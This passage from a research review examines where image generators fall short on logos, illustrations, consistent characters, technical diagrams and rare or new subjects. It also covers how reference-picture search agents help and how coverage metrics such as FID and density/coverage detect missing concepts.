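The tests that come closest to measuring exactness give the system a picture of the product. *Beyond Global Realism* (2026), which evaluates systems that show clothes on a person, scores logo preservation separately because logos are especially sensitive to distortion. For video advertisements, *AdSpark* (2026) has separate measures for packaging text and for the parts of a product that identify it. Both compare the result with the picture provided, so they test copying rather than what a model has learned about a brand.

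There appear to be no published figures on how accurately models reproduce a logo's shape, proportions, colour or letterforms when the prompt only names the logo. There is also little evidence on the leading commercial models. UNBRANDING and DOGS used open-weight generators from 2022 to 2024, and GPT-Image-2.5 or Nano Banana 2 could score very differently on either test.

Minor and regional brands are also missing from these tests. UNBRANDING used brands selected for their high global recognition. *BrandFusion* (2026), a study of branding in generated video, used 18 well-established brands and two fictional ones, and scored brand presence as yes or no. Zou and colleagues tested 100 brands but don't report whether the lift rose with a brand's fame.

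The imitation thresholds for people and painters suggest that a regional supermarket's logo would often be a coverage gap, because few captioned pictures show it. A model might need fewer pictures of a logo than of a face, because a logo changes little from picture to picture, or more, because the result has to be exact. A test could estimate the number by comparing how accurately a model reproduces famous and obscure logos with how many captioned pictures of each are in an open dataset.

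## What goes wrong with illustrations, cartoon characters and 3D renders?

Image generators go wrong with illustrations mainly when a detail has to be exact or has to stay the same across several pictures. Many different pictures would satisfy a request for a woodcut of a harbour, but a particular cartoon character has only one correct design. In a technical illustration, such as a drawing of a molecule, one misplaced line can make the picture wrong. Many benchmarks combine these tasks, so a low score for "illustration" may come from only one of them.

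### Drawing in a requested medium

*OneIG-Bench* (2025), a broad test of image models, includes 245 prompts for anime and stylised pictures. It sorts the styles into traditional art, such as Baroque and ukiyo-e; media, such as clay, crayon and watercolour; and an anime group that also includes comics, pixel art, Pixar and "3d rendering".

The team compared each picture with three reference images in the requested style, using CSD, the style network from Somepalli and colleagues, and a version of CLIP with extra training on style. The picture's score is the average of its highest similarity on each network. For example, a clay scene with CSD similarities of 0.30, 0.52 and 0.41 and a highest CLIP similarity of 0.38 scores (0.52 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.45.

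| Model | Traditional art | Media | Anime group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.532 | 0.404 | 0.411 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 0.383 | 0.365 | 0.524 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.336 | 0.365 | 0.452 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.367 | 0.298 | 0.391 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.356 | 0.315 | 0.335 |
| SDXL | 0.316 | 0.307 | 0.339 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.483 | 0.298 | 0.349 |

These numbers measure similarity, not success rates. Media scored lowest of the three groups for 18 of the 22 systems tested, but this doesn't show that clay is harder than Baroque, because the networks may score two clay scenes with different subjects as less similar than two Baroque paintings.

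Comparing models within a column is safer. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, beat most newer models on traditional art, and the team suggests that the cleaning of the model's training data preserved a wide range of styles. But it tied with FLUX.1-dev on media and scored lower on the anime group, so the results don't show that newer models have lost the ability to imitate crayon or clay.

Open-weight models look more competitive here than on named subjects. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports overall style scores of 0.418 for the open-weight Qwen-Image, 0.462 for OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and 0.377 for Google's Imagen 4. These figures don't cover the leading products of late 2026.

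### Photographic and glossy defaults

A low style score does not show what went wrong. The score would fall whether a requested woodcut came out as a photograph, a shiny render or a pencil sketch. The clearest evidence of drift towards photography is the excessive realism that Asperti and colleagues found in imitations of old paintings. Flat vector art and woodcuts may also come out too realistic, but the OneIG-Bench scores can't confirm it.

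The drift can also go the other way. The OneIG-Bench team made its portrait prompts longer, with explicit wording to keep anime-like figures out.

There is even less evidence of a glossy default. *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering* (2026) gives an example in which GPT Image 1.5 struggled to draw glossy pineapples. As the requested gloss increased, the model added pineapple-like texture instead. One example is weak evidence, but it counts against a glossy default.

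### Which commercial pictures get rejected?

For *ServImage*, Ji, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,070 paid design jobs from two Chinese freelancing platforms and gave them to 16 models. Trained annotators judged whether each of about 33,000 pictures was good enough to be paid for, and rejected 21,557. The "digital" category includes illustrations and original cartoon characters, but also web banners and app screens, and one job labelled "digital" is for rice packaging.

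A judge model, GPT-5-mini, scored the pictures on several qualities. The researchers treated the quality with the lowest score as the main fault of each rejected picture:

| Lowest-scoring quality | Portraits | Products | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting the brief | 40.8% | 64.7% | 48.3% |
| Consistency | 5.4% | 19.6% | 30.3% |
| Realism | 23.7% | 4.1% | 9.7% |
| Lettering | 5.5% | 4.6% | 5.8% |
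| Clarity | 17.7% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Aesthetics | 7.0% | 4.6% | 2.9% |

These are not the annotators' own reasons for rejecting the pictures. Accepted pictures also scored lowest, on average, on meeting the brief (3.48 out of 5), so the same sorting would probably find this fault in many of them too. Still, the gap between accepted and rejected pictures was largest for meeting the brief, at 0.39 standard deviations. For consistency, which came next among the main faults of digital work, the gap was 0.22.

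The high share of consistency faults in digital work is partly due to the number of pictures per job. The judge scored consistency only for edits and jobs with several pictures, and digital jobs required an average of 2.6 pictures, compared with 1.1 for portraits.

The acceptance rates suggest that text-to-image models are not weak at illustration in general. Annotators accepted 88.4% of Nano Banana Pro's digital pictures but only 25.0% of its portraits. They accepted 40.8% of the digital pictures from GPT-Image-1, 31.8% from Qwen-Image and 6.3% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Because the digital picture category includes different kinds of images, a model could do well on banners and still draw characters badly.

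The decisions are also rather noisy. Two annotators agreed on 67.9% of a sample of 2,000 pictures, while two people who each accepted a third at random would agree on about 55%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but a gap as large as the one between Nano Banana Pro and Stable Diffusion 3.5 is hard to explain by noise.

### Keeping a character the same

A model may score low on FactIP's animation, game and comic prompts because it never learned those rarer characters, so a low score doesn't show that it draws cartoons badly. FactIP also gives only one score for identity, so its results can't show how often a picture is right except for one detail, such as a belt or facial marking.

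The problem with an invented character is keeping its design the same from picture to picture. One ServImage job required 12 pictures of a virtual fitness coach. FLUX.1 Kontext Pro scored 4.29 out of 5 for meeting the brief and 5 for clarity, but only 2.5 for consistency.

This test could easily miss a small costume error. When a job has several pictures, Ji and colleagues count a requirement as met if at least one picture meets it. If the brief specified red shoes, a coach who wore them in only one of 12 pictures would pass. The errors in the other 11 might lower the consistency score, but the judge's instructions for sets focus on style, colours, layout and brand elements.

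GenOlympiad includes stricter tests, such as whether a comic character keeps the same hat, clothes and rings in every panel. These tests belong to its long-range consistency category, where Nano Banana Pro got everything right in 24.4% of tasks, GPT-Image-2.5 in 9.8% and FLUX.2-dev in 1.3%. Hu and colleagues selected prompts that earlier models did poorly on, so models should fail less often on an ordinary four-panel comic.

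GPT-Image-2.5's score in this category rose from 9.8% to 27.2% when a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what each part of the picture must contain. Rewriting may help less with an existing character, because the language model would need enough information about the costume to describe it.

### Technical illustrations

A technical illustration can look professional and still be useless. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 drawing tasks in ten subjects, modelled on school and university exams. GPT-5 compares each picture with a correct one and answers yes-or-no questions about it (6.9 on average), such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. A picture passes the strict test only if every answer is yes and it gets full marks for spelling, logical consistency and readability.

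| Image type | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1.5 | Seedream 4.5 | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 85.7% | 53.6% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| Plots and charts | 82.6% | 44.9% | 15.2% | 2.9% |
| Diagrams | 71.6% | 46.5% | 16.4% | 2.4% |
| Trees and graphs | 63.9% | 27.8% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Sheet music | 61.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Geometric shapes | 56.5% | 29.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Chemical structures | 51.2% | 31.0% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

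Even a model that makes few mistakes will fail this test fairly often. If it gets each of seven details right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right in 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of its pictures. Nano Banana Pro's overall pass rate was 70.2%, while its relaxed score, which gives credit for partly correct pictures, was 93.0 out of 100. FLUX.2-dev passed only 2.4% but had a relaxed score of 42.3, so many of its pictures were partly right. Hu and colleagues report that the newer GPT-Image-2 has a strict pass rate of 74.6%.

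The failures involve both missing knowledge and imprecise drawing. Wang and colleagues argue that open-weight models often contain the relevant facts but can't turn them into a readable figure. In one history task, FLUX.2-dev highlighted roughly the right regions for Egypt, Iran, India and China but didn't put the required graphics inside them. This supports their view, but a few examples can't show how common the problem is. The pass rates may also overstate how well the models would draw real textbook figures, because the team removed figures with too many parts.

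General measures of prompt matching, such as CLIPScore, miss these errors. When five experts rated 250 pictures by GPT-Image-1, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with CLIPScore, compared with 0.84 for GenExam's relaxed score.

### What a "3D" score measures

A "3D render" usually refers to a visual style with shaded surfaces, soft light and materials such as plastic or clay. This style is separate from spatial reasoning, which means getting the geometry right. For example, a render of a vinyl toy can look convincing even if its perspective is impossible.

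OneIG-Bench tests the 3D render look, but the published table includes it in the anime average. One of the benchmark's prompts asks for a "3d rendering look" and an "acrylic pour painting style" in the same picture. A model that follows both instructions could produce an image that doesn't closely match a reference image of an ordinary render.

GenOlympiad's category for spatial and 3D reasoning tests perspective and the unfolding of solid shapes. GPT-Image-2.5 got 18.4% of these tasks completely right, Nano Banana Pro 11.2%, Nano Banana 2 8.1% and FLUX.2-dev 5.6%. Rewriting the prompts had helped with consistency, but it did not help here. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score fell to 12.5%, and its relaxed score barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. A more detailed description apparently doesn't improve the generator's control of geometry.

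Two language models that draw by writing code, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did better but still failed most of the tasks, scoring 28.2% and 26.7%. Code can place a corner at exact coordinates.

In GenExam's breakdown by topic, all 11 models' relaxed scores were at least as high for solid geometry as for plane geometry, so depth alone doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-Image-1.5, for example, scored 76.0 on solid geometry and 63.0 on plane geometry.

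None of these benchmarks separately scores whether a character's front and side views agree, or how well a model turns a flat cartoon into a 3D render. Designers need models to do both for toys and animation. Inconsistent views are a plausible failure, but the GenOlympiad and GenExam scores are only indirect evidence of it.

### When a realism score marks down a correct drawing

A flat drawing can lose marks for being flat. The instructions for ServImage's judge reserve the top realism mark for pictures that are "completely photorealistic", so even a perfect cartoon can't earn it. FLUX 1.1 Pro's picture of an animal reading scored 4.5 for meeting the brief, 5 for both clarity and aesthetics, and 4 for realism. The researchers listed it as a realism failure because realism was its lowest mark. The instructions for aesthetics also reward contrast that creates depth, which many flat designs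 avoid on purpose.

The judge doesn't seem to have applied the wording literally. Rejected pictures averaged 4.22 out of 5 for realism, although most were product and digital designs. The penalty for a drawing may therefore be about one point, which matters most when several good pictures have similar scores.

Pictures that are less often correct can also score higher for attractiveness. Across all of GenOlympiad, GPT-6 Astra's code-drawn pictures passed 40.5% of tasks, compared with 14.9% for GPT-Image-2.5. But GPT-4.1, which judged aesthetics, scored GPT-6 Astra lower, at 4.61 out of 10 compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5. This doesn't prove a bias against flat drawings, because the code-drawn pictures may be less attractive.

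In ServImage, average aesthetic scores for commercial work were nearly the same for accepted pictures (4.14) and rejected ones (4.15). Training a model to raise such a score could change the look of its illustrations without making clients more likely to pay for them.

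## Does giving the model reference pictures close the gap?

Reference pictures close much of the gap for faces, characters and products, as long as somebody finds the right ones. They also help diagnose why a model fails. If a model draws an actor correctly after receiving two photographs of him, it had the drawing skill and lacked only information about his appearance. If it still fails, it may draw badly or be poor at using reference pictures.

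A successful image can also be misleading, because the model may have simply copied its reference. A good test therefore requires a pose or scene that the reference does not show.

### Background text or pictures?

In the pilot study for Unify-Agent, Chen and colleagues tested Bagel on 200 FactIP requests and found that two real pictures of a subject helped far more than background text did. Supplying the text and pictures together helped slightly less than the pictures alone, perhaps because most background text is not about appearance.

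The pilot may overstate how much reference pictures would help a user. The team calls the two pictures given to the model "ground-truth" references, its usual term for the pictures that the judge compares with the result. If the model and the judge had the same pictures, copying a face or costume would have scored especially well. Users also have to find their own pictures.

### How Unify-Agent looks up a subject

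The full system searches for its own reference pictures. Suppose a user asks for a Labubu, a collectible toy, on a beach at sunset. The model first lists the visual details it is missing, such as the toy's face and proportions. It then searches the web for text about Labubu, uses what it finds to write a better image search, and keeps two pictures from the results. Next, it rewrites the prompt to separate what must stay true to the toy from what the user wants in the scene. Finally, it generates the image from the rewritten prompt and the two pictures, ignoring the raw search text.

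Chen and colleagues taught Bagel this routine with 143,000 worked examples. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the searches, Nano Banana Pro drew a picture from each result, and GPT-4o checked the likeness. The team discarded an example after five failed drawings, so the training set leaves out many subjects for which the search found nothing usable.

They then removed one step at a time and ran FactIP again:

| Version | Relevance (likeness) | Overall score |
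|---|---|---|
| Bagel alone | 44.9 | 50.9 |
| Unify-Agent without image search | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| Unify-Agent without prompt rewriting | 60.2 | 62.9 |
| Unify-Agent without text search | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Full Unify-Agent | 72.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the improvement depends on the pictures. The version without image search still had the extra training and the text search, but it gained only 5.3 points, compared with 22.3 for the full system.

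Adding text search to a system that already had reference pictures raised its score by 7.8 points, whereas in the pilot the extra text slightly hurt results. The full system uses text to find better reference pictures, and its rewriting step can drop irrelevant material. Without that step, clarity fell from 91.2 to 83.0, so unprocessed search results made the generated images less clear as well as less accurate.

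The gains were largest for subjects with one specific appearance. Toys rose from 33.5 to 76.3, artworks from 31.6 to 65.3 and celebrities from 46.1 to 71.9. Food rose only from 76.5 to 80.2, and festivals fell from 75.2 to 74.0, a difference that means little with about ten prompts. The pattern was the same on KITTEN, where likeness rose from 1.58 to 3.97 out of 5 for insects but stayed at about 4.1 for vehicles, which Bagel already drew well. We would expect this if Bagel mainly lacked knowledge.

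The gap did not close completely. Unify-Agent scored 71.9 on celebrities, well below Nano Banana 2's 92.5, and the ablation can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to poor search results and how much to Bagel's handling of good ones.

### World-To-Image and the NICE prompts

*World-to-Image* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2025) adds a lookup system to OmniGen2, an open-weight model, without changing the model itself. A language model scores each generated picture and decides whether to rewrite the prompt, fetch reference pictures or do both. By default, the system makes two rounds of changes.

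The team tested it on NICE (Niche Concept Evaluation), a set of 100 prompts in five equal groups: memes, recent news, pop culture, niche concepts, and a group for artists, celebrities and influencers. Many prompts combine two subjects or refer to events after 2024. For accuracy to the prompt, OmniGen2 scored 75.5 out of 100 alone, 76.4 with prompt rewriting, 79.7 with reference pictures and 86.8 with both. Using both raised the score by more than twice the sum of the separate gains. One likely reason is that the rewritten prompt refers to the pictures by number and specifies what the generator should take from each.

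These scores are weak evidence of likeness, because the grader had the prompt and the generated picture but no real picture of the subject. On the prompt group that includes celebrities, World-To-Image scored 81.5, while SDXL with a text-only prompt rewriter scored 83.7. SDXL may have learned what some of these people look like, or the grader may have scored wrong faces as correct. With only 20 prompts, the difference could also be chance.

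Lookup probably doesn't explain the whole gain either. Accuracy also rose by 5.5 and 6.2 points on two collections of mostly ordinary prompts, where missing knowledge should matter less. About half of the 11.3-point gain on NICE may therefore come from better wording and repeated attempts.

### Subjects that are only days old

A cleaner test uses subjects that did not exist when developers trained the models. *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces Savanna, a benchmark of 500 prompts based on news published in July 2026. The prompts cover subjects such as new football kits, game costumes, album covers and cars. The team kept a subject only if at least half of the first eight image results showed something else, so the prompts are harder than an average request for something new.

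A judge model compares each generated picture with a real one:

score = 100 × (0.8 × identity + 0.2 × scene)

The identity mark is 1 for the right subject, 0.2 for a partial match and 0 for the wrong one. The scene mark is the share of the other requested details that appear. A perfect scene with the wrong subject scores 20. Even with built-in web search on, GPT-Image-2 scored only 26.4, Nano Banana Pro 26.1 and Nano Banana 2 34.9.

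The kind of search may explain part of this. According to *Gen-Searcher* (2026), which describes a search agent for image generation, Nano Banana Pro's built-in search retrieved text but no reference pictures. A search agent is a language model that looks things up in several steps before handing its findings to the generator. Li, Qin and colleagues tried several agents with two generators, Nano Banana Pro and the open-weight Qwen-Image-Edit:

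| Search agent | Prompts with a correct reference | Score with Nano Banana Pro | Score with Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify-Agent | 23.2% | 31.6 | 24.9 |
| Gen-Searcher | 43.5% | 47.3 | 37.9 |
| SCOPE, using GPT-6 Astra | 51.5% | 47.6 | 37.3 |
| Ranger-8B | 67.2% | 58.9 | 46.8 |

Nano Banana Pro's score rose from 26.1 to 58.9 when it received references and a refined prompt from Ranger-8B, the team's own agent. The generator was the same, so it could clearly already draw many of these subjects but lacked information about them. Unify-Agent did well on FactIP but found a correct reference for fewer than a quarter of the prompts here, so a system that can look up an established toy may still fail on one released this week.

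Ranger is a small model, with 8 billion parameters, but the team trained it for this task on about 15,000 successful searches. It reads about the subject before looking for pictures. For a redesigned soft-drink bottle, it might learn that the new version has a black cap, and use that to reject pictures of the old one. It then checks the remaining pictures against their source pages and one another, and crops out surrounding objects.

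Even with a correct reference, both generators seem to have sometimes lost the subject's identity, Qwen-Image-Edit more often than Nano Banana Pro. If they got 90% of the scene details right, which is worth 18 points, Nano Banana Pro's average identity mark would be (58.9 − 18) / 80, or about 0.51, and Qwen-Image-Edit's would be 0.36. Both marks are low given that the generators had a correct reference for 67% of the prompts.

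Correct reference pictures also become easier to find in the days after a release. For 50 newly released subjects, the first eight image results included a correct picture in 68% of searches within a day of release, 76% after three days and 80% after a week.

### Recognising a subject without being able to draw it

Some models can identify a subject in a photograph but cannot draw it. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested both abilities on 300 animals, plants and places. The set has no categories for people, artworks or logos, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

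The researchers tested recognition by asking questions about real photographs. They tested drawing by describing each subject without naming it, then comparing the generated image with real photographs using embeddings from the vision network DINOv3. Bagel scored 0.937 for recognition and 0.295 for drawing. These two scores can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of correct answers and the second is an average similarity. But GPT-Image-1 scored 0.689 on the same drawing test, so Bagel's drawings were poor even though it answered nearly all the recognition questions correctly.

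Part of the problem was working out what the description meant. One prompt described a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica placed in New York in 1989, which the model had to identify as the *Charging Bull*. Every model did worse with such descriptions than with the subject's name. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that the models can render the subjects but fail to apply their reasoning when generating the picture. That conclusion seems too strong for rare subjects, since the prompts in FactIP include the subject's name and Bagel still gets many of them wrong.

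Recognition also requires less information than drawing. A lion's head on a fish's body is enough to identify the Merlion, Singapore's mascot, but a faithful picture needs the right shape for every part. A model that recognises a subject but draws it badly has learned something about it. That information may not reach the part of the model that generates images, or it may not be detailed enough.

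In one case, the model had the right information but left it out of the picture. Bagel correctly reasoned that an indirect prompt called for the words "I Have a Dream" but failed to draw them. When the researchers entered the expanded prompt from its reasoning as a new prompt, the words appeared. This works for words because a prompt can spell them out, but no description specifies a face as completely.

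Testers can narrow down the cause of a bad portrait of an actor by asking the model to identify him in a clear photograph. If it can't, it probably never learned his face. If it can, the problem is more likely the link between his name and the drawing. This check is less useful with products that refuse to identify real people.

### Training on a few pictures

Before image generators commonly accepted reference pictures, users could fine-tune a model on a few pictures of one subject with methods such as DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. In the KITTEN results that Chen and colleagues list, DreamBooth scored 2.82 out of 5 for likeness and Custom Diffusion scored 2.70, compared with 2.39 for Stable Diffusion. Fine-tuning can suit a studio that draws the same mascot every week, but each new subject needs its own pictures and training run.

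It would be hard to cover every subject this way. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, extracted 31,537 visual subjects from users' requests and found that 93.1% appeared in only one prompt. They argue that no feasible training set could cover such demand. The percentage depends on sample size, since many of these subjects would appear again in a larger sample, and a subject that users rarely request may still be common in training data. But new subjects will keep appearing after any training run ends.

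### Wrong pictures and unnecessary searches

Search engines often return a picture of something close to the right subject, such as a club's kit from last season instead of its new one, the poster of an older film with the same title, or a different person with the same name. A generator that receives the wrong picture may reproduce it accurately, and the result can look more convincing than a generic guess.

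Some systems make this more likely. If an image search finds nothing, World-To-Image rewrites the query in more common terms. Its instructions give the example of replacing "Dr Strange" with "Marvel superhero with cape", which could easily return pictures of Thor. The instructions also require the system to choose at least one picture, even when none is a good match.

Wang and colleagues found that running a search for every prompt lowered quality on many prompts the generator could already handle. The open-weight generators they tested followed everything in a reference, including irrelevant details. A search that helps a weak generator may also harm one that has already learned the subject. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the search agent and the generator together, so that the agent would search only for what the generator could not learn.

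### Copying more than the subject

A reference picture shows a pose, a background and lighting as well as a subject, and the generator may copy all of them. The KITTEN results suggest that this can make a model much worse at following the rest of the prompt. Instruct-Imagen, a Google model that accepts reference pictures, scored 3.72 for likeness, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary Imagen. But it scored only 2.63 for following the rest of the prompt, compared with Imagen's 3.61.

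Cropping reduces the problem. On 102 Savanna prompts for which Ranger cropped the reference, using the crop instead of the full picture raised the identity score by 6.3 points with Qwen-Image-Edit and 3.8 with Nano Banana Pro. *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the whole picture but tells the generator which features to preserve and which background elements to ignore.

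A painter's style is harder to separate from a reference picture, because composition and subject matter can be part of the style. Atelier, the system for avoiding painters' clichés, retrieves small patches of paintings instead of relying on whole ones. Models don't always keep to a style even when given examples, as when Gemini 3 Pro drifted towards famous art.

For a logo, the official file is usually better than any generated version. A designer can place the file on the finished picture and keep the logo's exact proportions, but a generator given the file as a reference still has to redraw the logo.

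### Rights and consent

Looking up reference pictures can undo the protection that people get from being absent from the training data. An illustrator may have persuaded a developer to leave out all her work, but a search agent can still find it online and give it to the generator as an example. A model that has never learned a private person's face may also be able to draw it from a single public photograph. A test of the model's weights alone, like NAMESAKES, would not reveal this.

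Reference pictures can also be selected without regard to permission. When Chen and colleagues built their training examples, they ranked pictures by whether they showed the right subject, how prominent it was, how sharp the picture was and whether it had a watermark. They rejected pictures with large watermarks because these make poor references. None of the criteria covered whether the photographer had licensed the picture or whether the person in it had agreed to its use.

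Providers' rules may not fit this kind of system either. In 2025, OpenAI required a person's consent before users edited that person's picture, but it allowed users to request many public figures by name. A product that looks up a photograph and draws from it falls between these two cases, because the user types only a name but the result depends on a particular photograph, which the user may never see.

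## How can gaps be found when nobody knows where to look?

Evaluators can search for gaps by starting with a large collection of real pictures instead of a list of names. They generate pictures to match the collection, then look for real ones that no generated picture resembles. This can reveal kinds of image the model misses that nobody thought to test, such as cartoons or bird feeders. It works much less well for individual people and painters, because the networks that compare the pictures often can't distinguish one person or painter from another, and most collections contain too few pictures of each.

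### What a list leaves out

FactIP has a category for mascots but none for logos, so distorting logos doesn't lower a model's score. The 27 failure modes in *FineGRAIN* come from user complaints, and each has 25 to 30 handwritten prompts. Complaints are a poor guide to gaps in coverage of obscure subjects, since few users can tell when a little-known person's face is wrong.

Automation can make a list much longer. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combines one of 758 things with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "dog" with "jumping". The image model draws each combination 25 times, and a vision-language model picks which of several related words best describes each picture. A combination fails if fewer than 80% of the answers are right. When "dog" alone fails, the program skips every longer prompt about dogs.

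The program found 247,430 failing combinations in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 439,942 in SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. SDXL Turbo failed on only 91 of the 758 things when they had no attributes, compared with 162 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the program skipped fewer of the longer prompts for SDXL Turbo and had more chances to find errors. The higher count therefore doesn't mean that SDXL Turbo is worse.

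None of these failures involves a named subject, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues deliberately left proper nouns off their list, which has "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". They checked the list against four existing sets of prompts and captions, and it contained 88% to 96% of the terms in them. A subject missing from all four sets would not lower those percentages.

### Why a single distance hides what is missing

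FID, the most widely used comparison between generated and real pictures, needs no list of subjects. A network turns every picture into an embedding. FID then summarises each set by the average of its embeddings and their spread around that average, and measures the distance between the two summaries. If an embedding were just one number, the formula would be:

FID = (difference between the averages)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

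Suppose that number measures how much a picture looks like a cartoon. A real collection has six photographs at 0 and four cartoons at 10, so its average is 4 and its standard deviation is about 4.9. If a model produces only photographs, all at 0, its images have an average and a standard deviation of 0. Its FID is 4² + 4.9², or about 40.

Another model draws photographs and cartoons in the right proportion, but a flaw adds 6.32 to every number. Its standard deviation is correct and its average is off by 6.32, so its FID is also about 40, even though only this second model can draw cartoons. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) mentions earlier work that found this problem in practice, where two models had similar FID scores but differed in realism and variety.

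FID is even less sensitive to one missing person. If 10 of 10,000 real pictures show an actress and the model replaces her with strangers, the average embedding moves by only a thousandth of the difference between her pictures and theirs.

### Density and the coverage score

Naeem and colleagues proposed two separate scores. Density measures how realistic the generated pictures are, and the coverage score measures how much of the real collection they match. To calculate both, evaluators draw a sphere around each real picture's embedding, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. With N real pictures and M generated ones, the scores are:

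density = (number of times a generated picture falls inside a real picture's sphere) / (k × M)

coverage score = (number of real pictures with at least one generated picture in their sphere) / N

A generated picture that falls inside three spheres counts three times towards density.

Another collection also has six photographs and four cartoons, this time with full embeddings that place the photographs far from the cartoons. We set k to 3, and a model generates ten convincing photographs. Each falls inside three of the real photographs' spheres, and each of those six spheres contains at least one generated photograph. The density is 30 / (3 × 10) = 1, the expected value when generated and real pictures come from the same distribution. But the coverage score is 6/10 = 0.6, because no generated picture is close to any of the four cartoons.

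Even a model that matched the real distribution exactly would usually score below 1 for coverage in such a small test. A formula that Naeem and colleagues derived gives an average score of about 0.91 for such a model with these numbers, and about 0.97 with their recommended settings of 10,000 real pictures, 10,000 generated ones and k = 5.

If k is too large, the measure can miss gaps in rare subjects. Each cartoon in the example has only three other cartoons as neighbours, so with k = 4 its sphere would reach the nearest photograph. A generated photograph could then fall inside the sphere, and the cartoon would count as covered even though the model can't draw it. With the recommended k of 5, a collection needs at least six pictures of an actress before the spheres around them can exclude pictures of other people.

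Unlike FID, the coverage score lets evaluators identify and look at the real pictures whose spheres are empty. In the example, all four of these pictures are cartoons. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, a group of empty spheres around woodcuts could reveal a gap that no benchmark had listed.

### When one picture covers too many

Both scores can be misleadingly high. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) give an example in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* where k is 2 and two generated pictures each fall inside three spheres, so each scores 3/2. A third picture resembles nothing real and scores 0. The average density is 1, which looks perfect. Capping each picture's contribution at 1 lowers the average to 2/3 and reveals the bad picture. *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable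 as the number of samples grows.

A single picture can sharply raise the coverage score. Suppose the model in the earlier example also produces one cartoon, near the middle of the four real ones. That cartoon could fall inside all four spheres and raise the score from 0.6 to 1, even though the model almost never draws cartoons.

Salvy and colleagues reduce this problem by counting up to k generated pictures in each sphere. With k = 3, the lone generated cartoon would add only a third of a point for each real cartoon. If every photograph's sphere contained at least three generated pictures, the score would be (6 + 4/3) / 10, or about 0.73. Finally, they rescale the score so that 0.7 means the same coverage as a set with 70% good pictures and 30% worthless ones.

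### Can't draw it, or doesn't by default?

A low coverage score doesn't prove that a model can't draw the missing pictures, because the prompts may have been too vague. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, February 2026) tested how much the prompt matters. The researchers took 100,000 photographs from 200 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and generated counterparts with open models released between 2022 and 2025. Some prompts contained only the name of the class. Others added GPT-4.1-nano's two- or three-sentence description of a real photograph.

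Detailed captions raised coverage and lowered density, probably because short prompts produce similar pictures that resemble the most common kinds in the real collection. For example, the prompt "teapot" might return one clean, attractive teapot after another, even though the same model could draw a chipped teapot on a cluttered draining board if the prompt described one.

The paper is inconsistent about this result. Its introduction links detailed captions to high density and low coverage, but its discussion describes both scores as improving. The account above follows the results section, which describes the measurements most directly.

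Evaluators can use the same comparison to investigate uncovered pictures. If a detailed caption fills the empty spheres, the original prompt was probably too vague, but if they stay empty, a coverage gap is more likely. This test works better for a teapot than for a face, since no description fully specifies a face. The study also used CLIP embeddings and general classes, so its scores contain little information about named subjects.

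### Finding missing concepts with a sparse autoencoder

Evaluators who find an uncovered picture may not know which part of it the model failed to match. A garden photograph could be uncovered because of its bird feeder, its light or the lettering on a sign. In 2025, Bohacek and colleagues, who introduced the idea of conceptual blindspots, developed a method that tries to identify the missing part.

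The researchers took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and used each caption to generate a picture with each of four older models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then turned all the pictures, real and generated, into embeddings with DINOv2, a vision network trained on images without captions.

A sparse autoencoder then broke each embedding into simpler parts. This is a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of concepts:

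embedding ≈ a₁ × concept₁ + a₂ × concept₂ + …

The numbers a₁, a₂ and so on, called activations, measure how strongly each concept appears in the picture. The dictionary has 32,000 concepts, but nearly all their activations are zero for any one picture. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, so researchers work out what each one means by looking at the pictures that activate it most. The team required each concept to be a weighted average of real embeddings, because otherwise the dictionary can change a lot from one training run to the next.

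For each concept, the team compared the average activations:

score = σ(average activation in generated pictures − average activation in real pictures)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 0.5, and a difference of about 2.2 in either direction reaches the threshold for a suppressed (0.1) or exaggerated (0.9) concept.

The paper also writes this score as a ratio of probabilities, but with the opposite sign on the activations. In that ratio, a concept's probability is proportional to e raised to minus its activation, so a stronger activation makes the concept less probable. A concept that was much too common in generated pictures would then score near 0 and count as suppressed. The version above fits the paper's description of suppressed concepts as having "disproportionately low activation". It equals g / (g + r), where g is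 e raised to the average activation in generated pictures and r is e raised to the average activation in real ones.

### What the four older models left out

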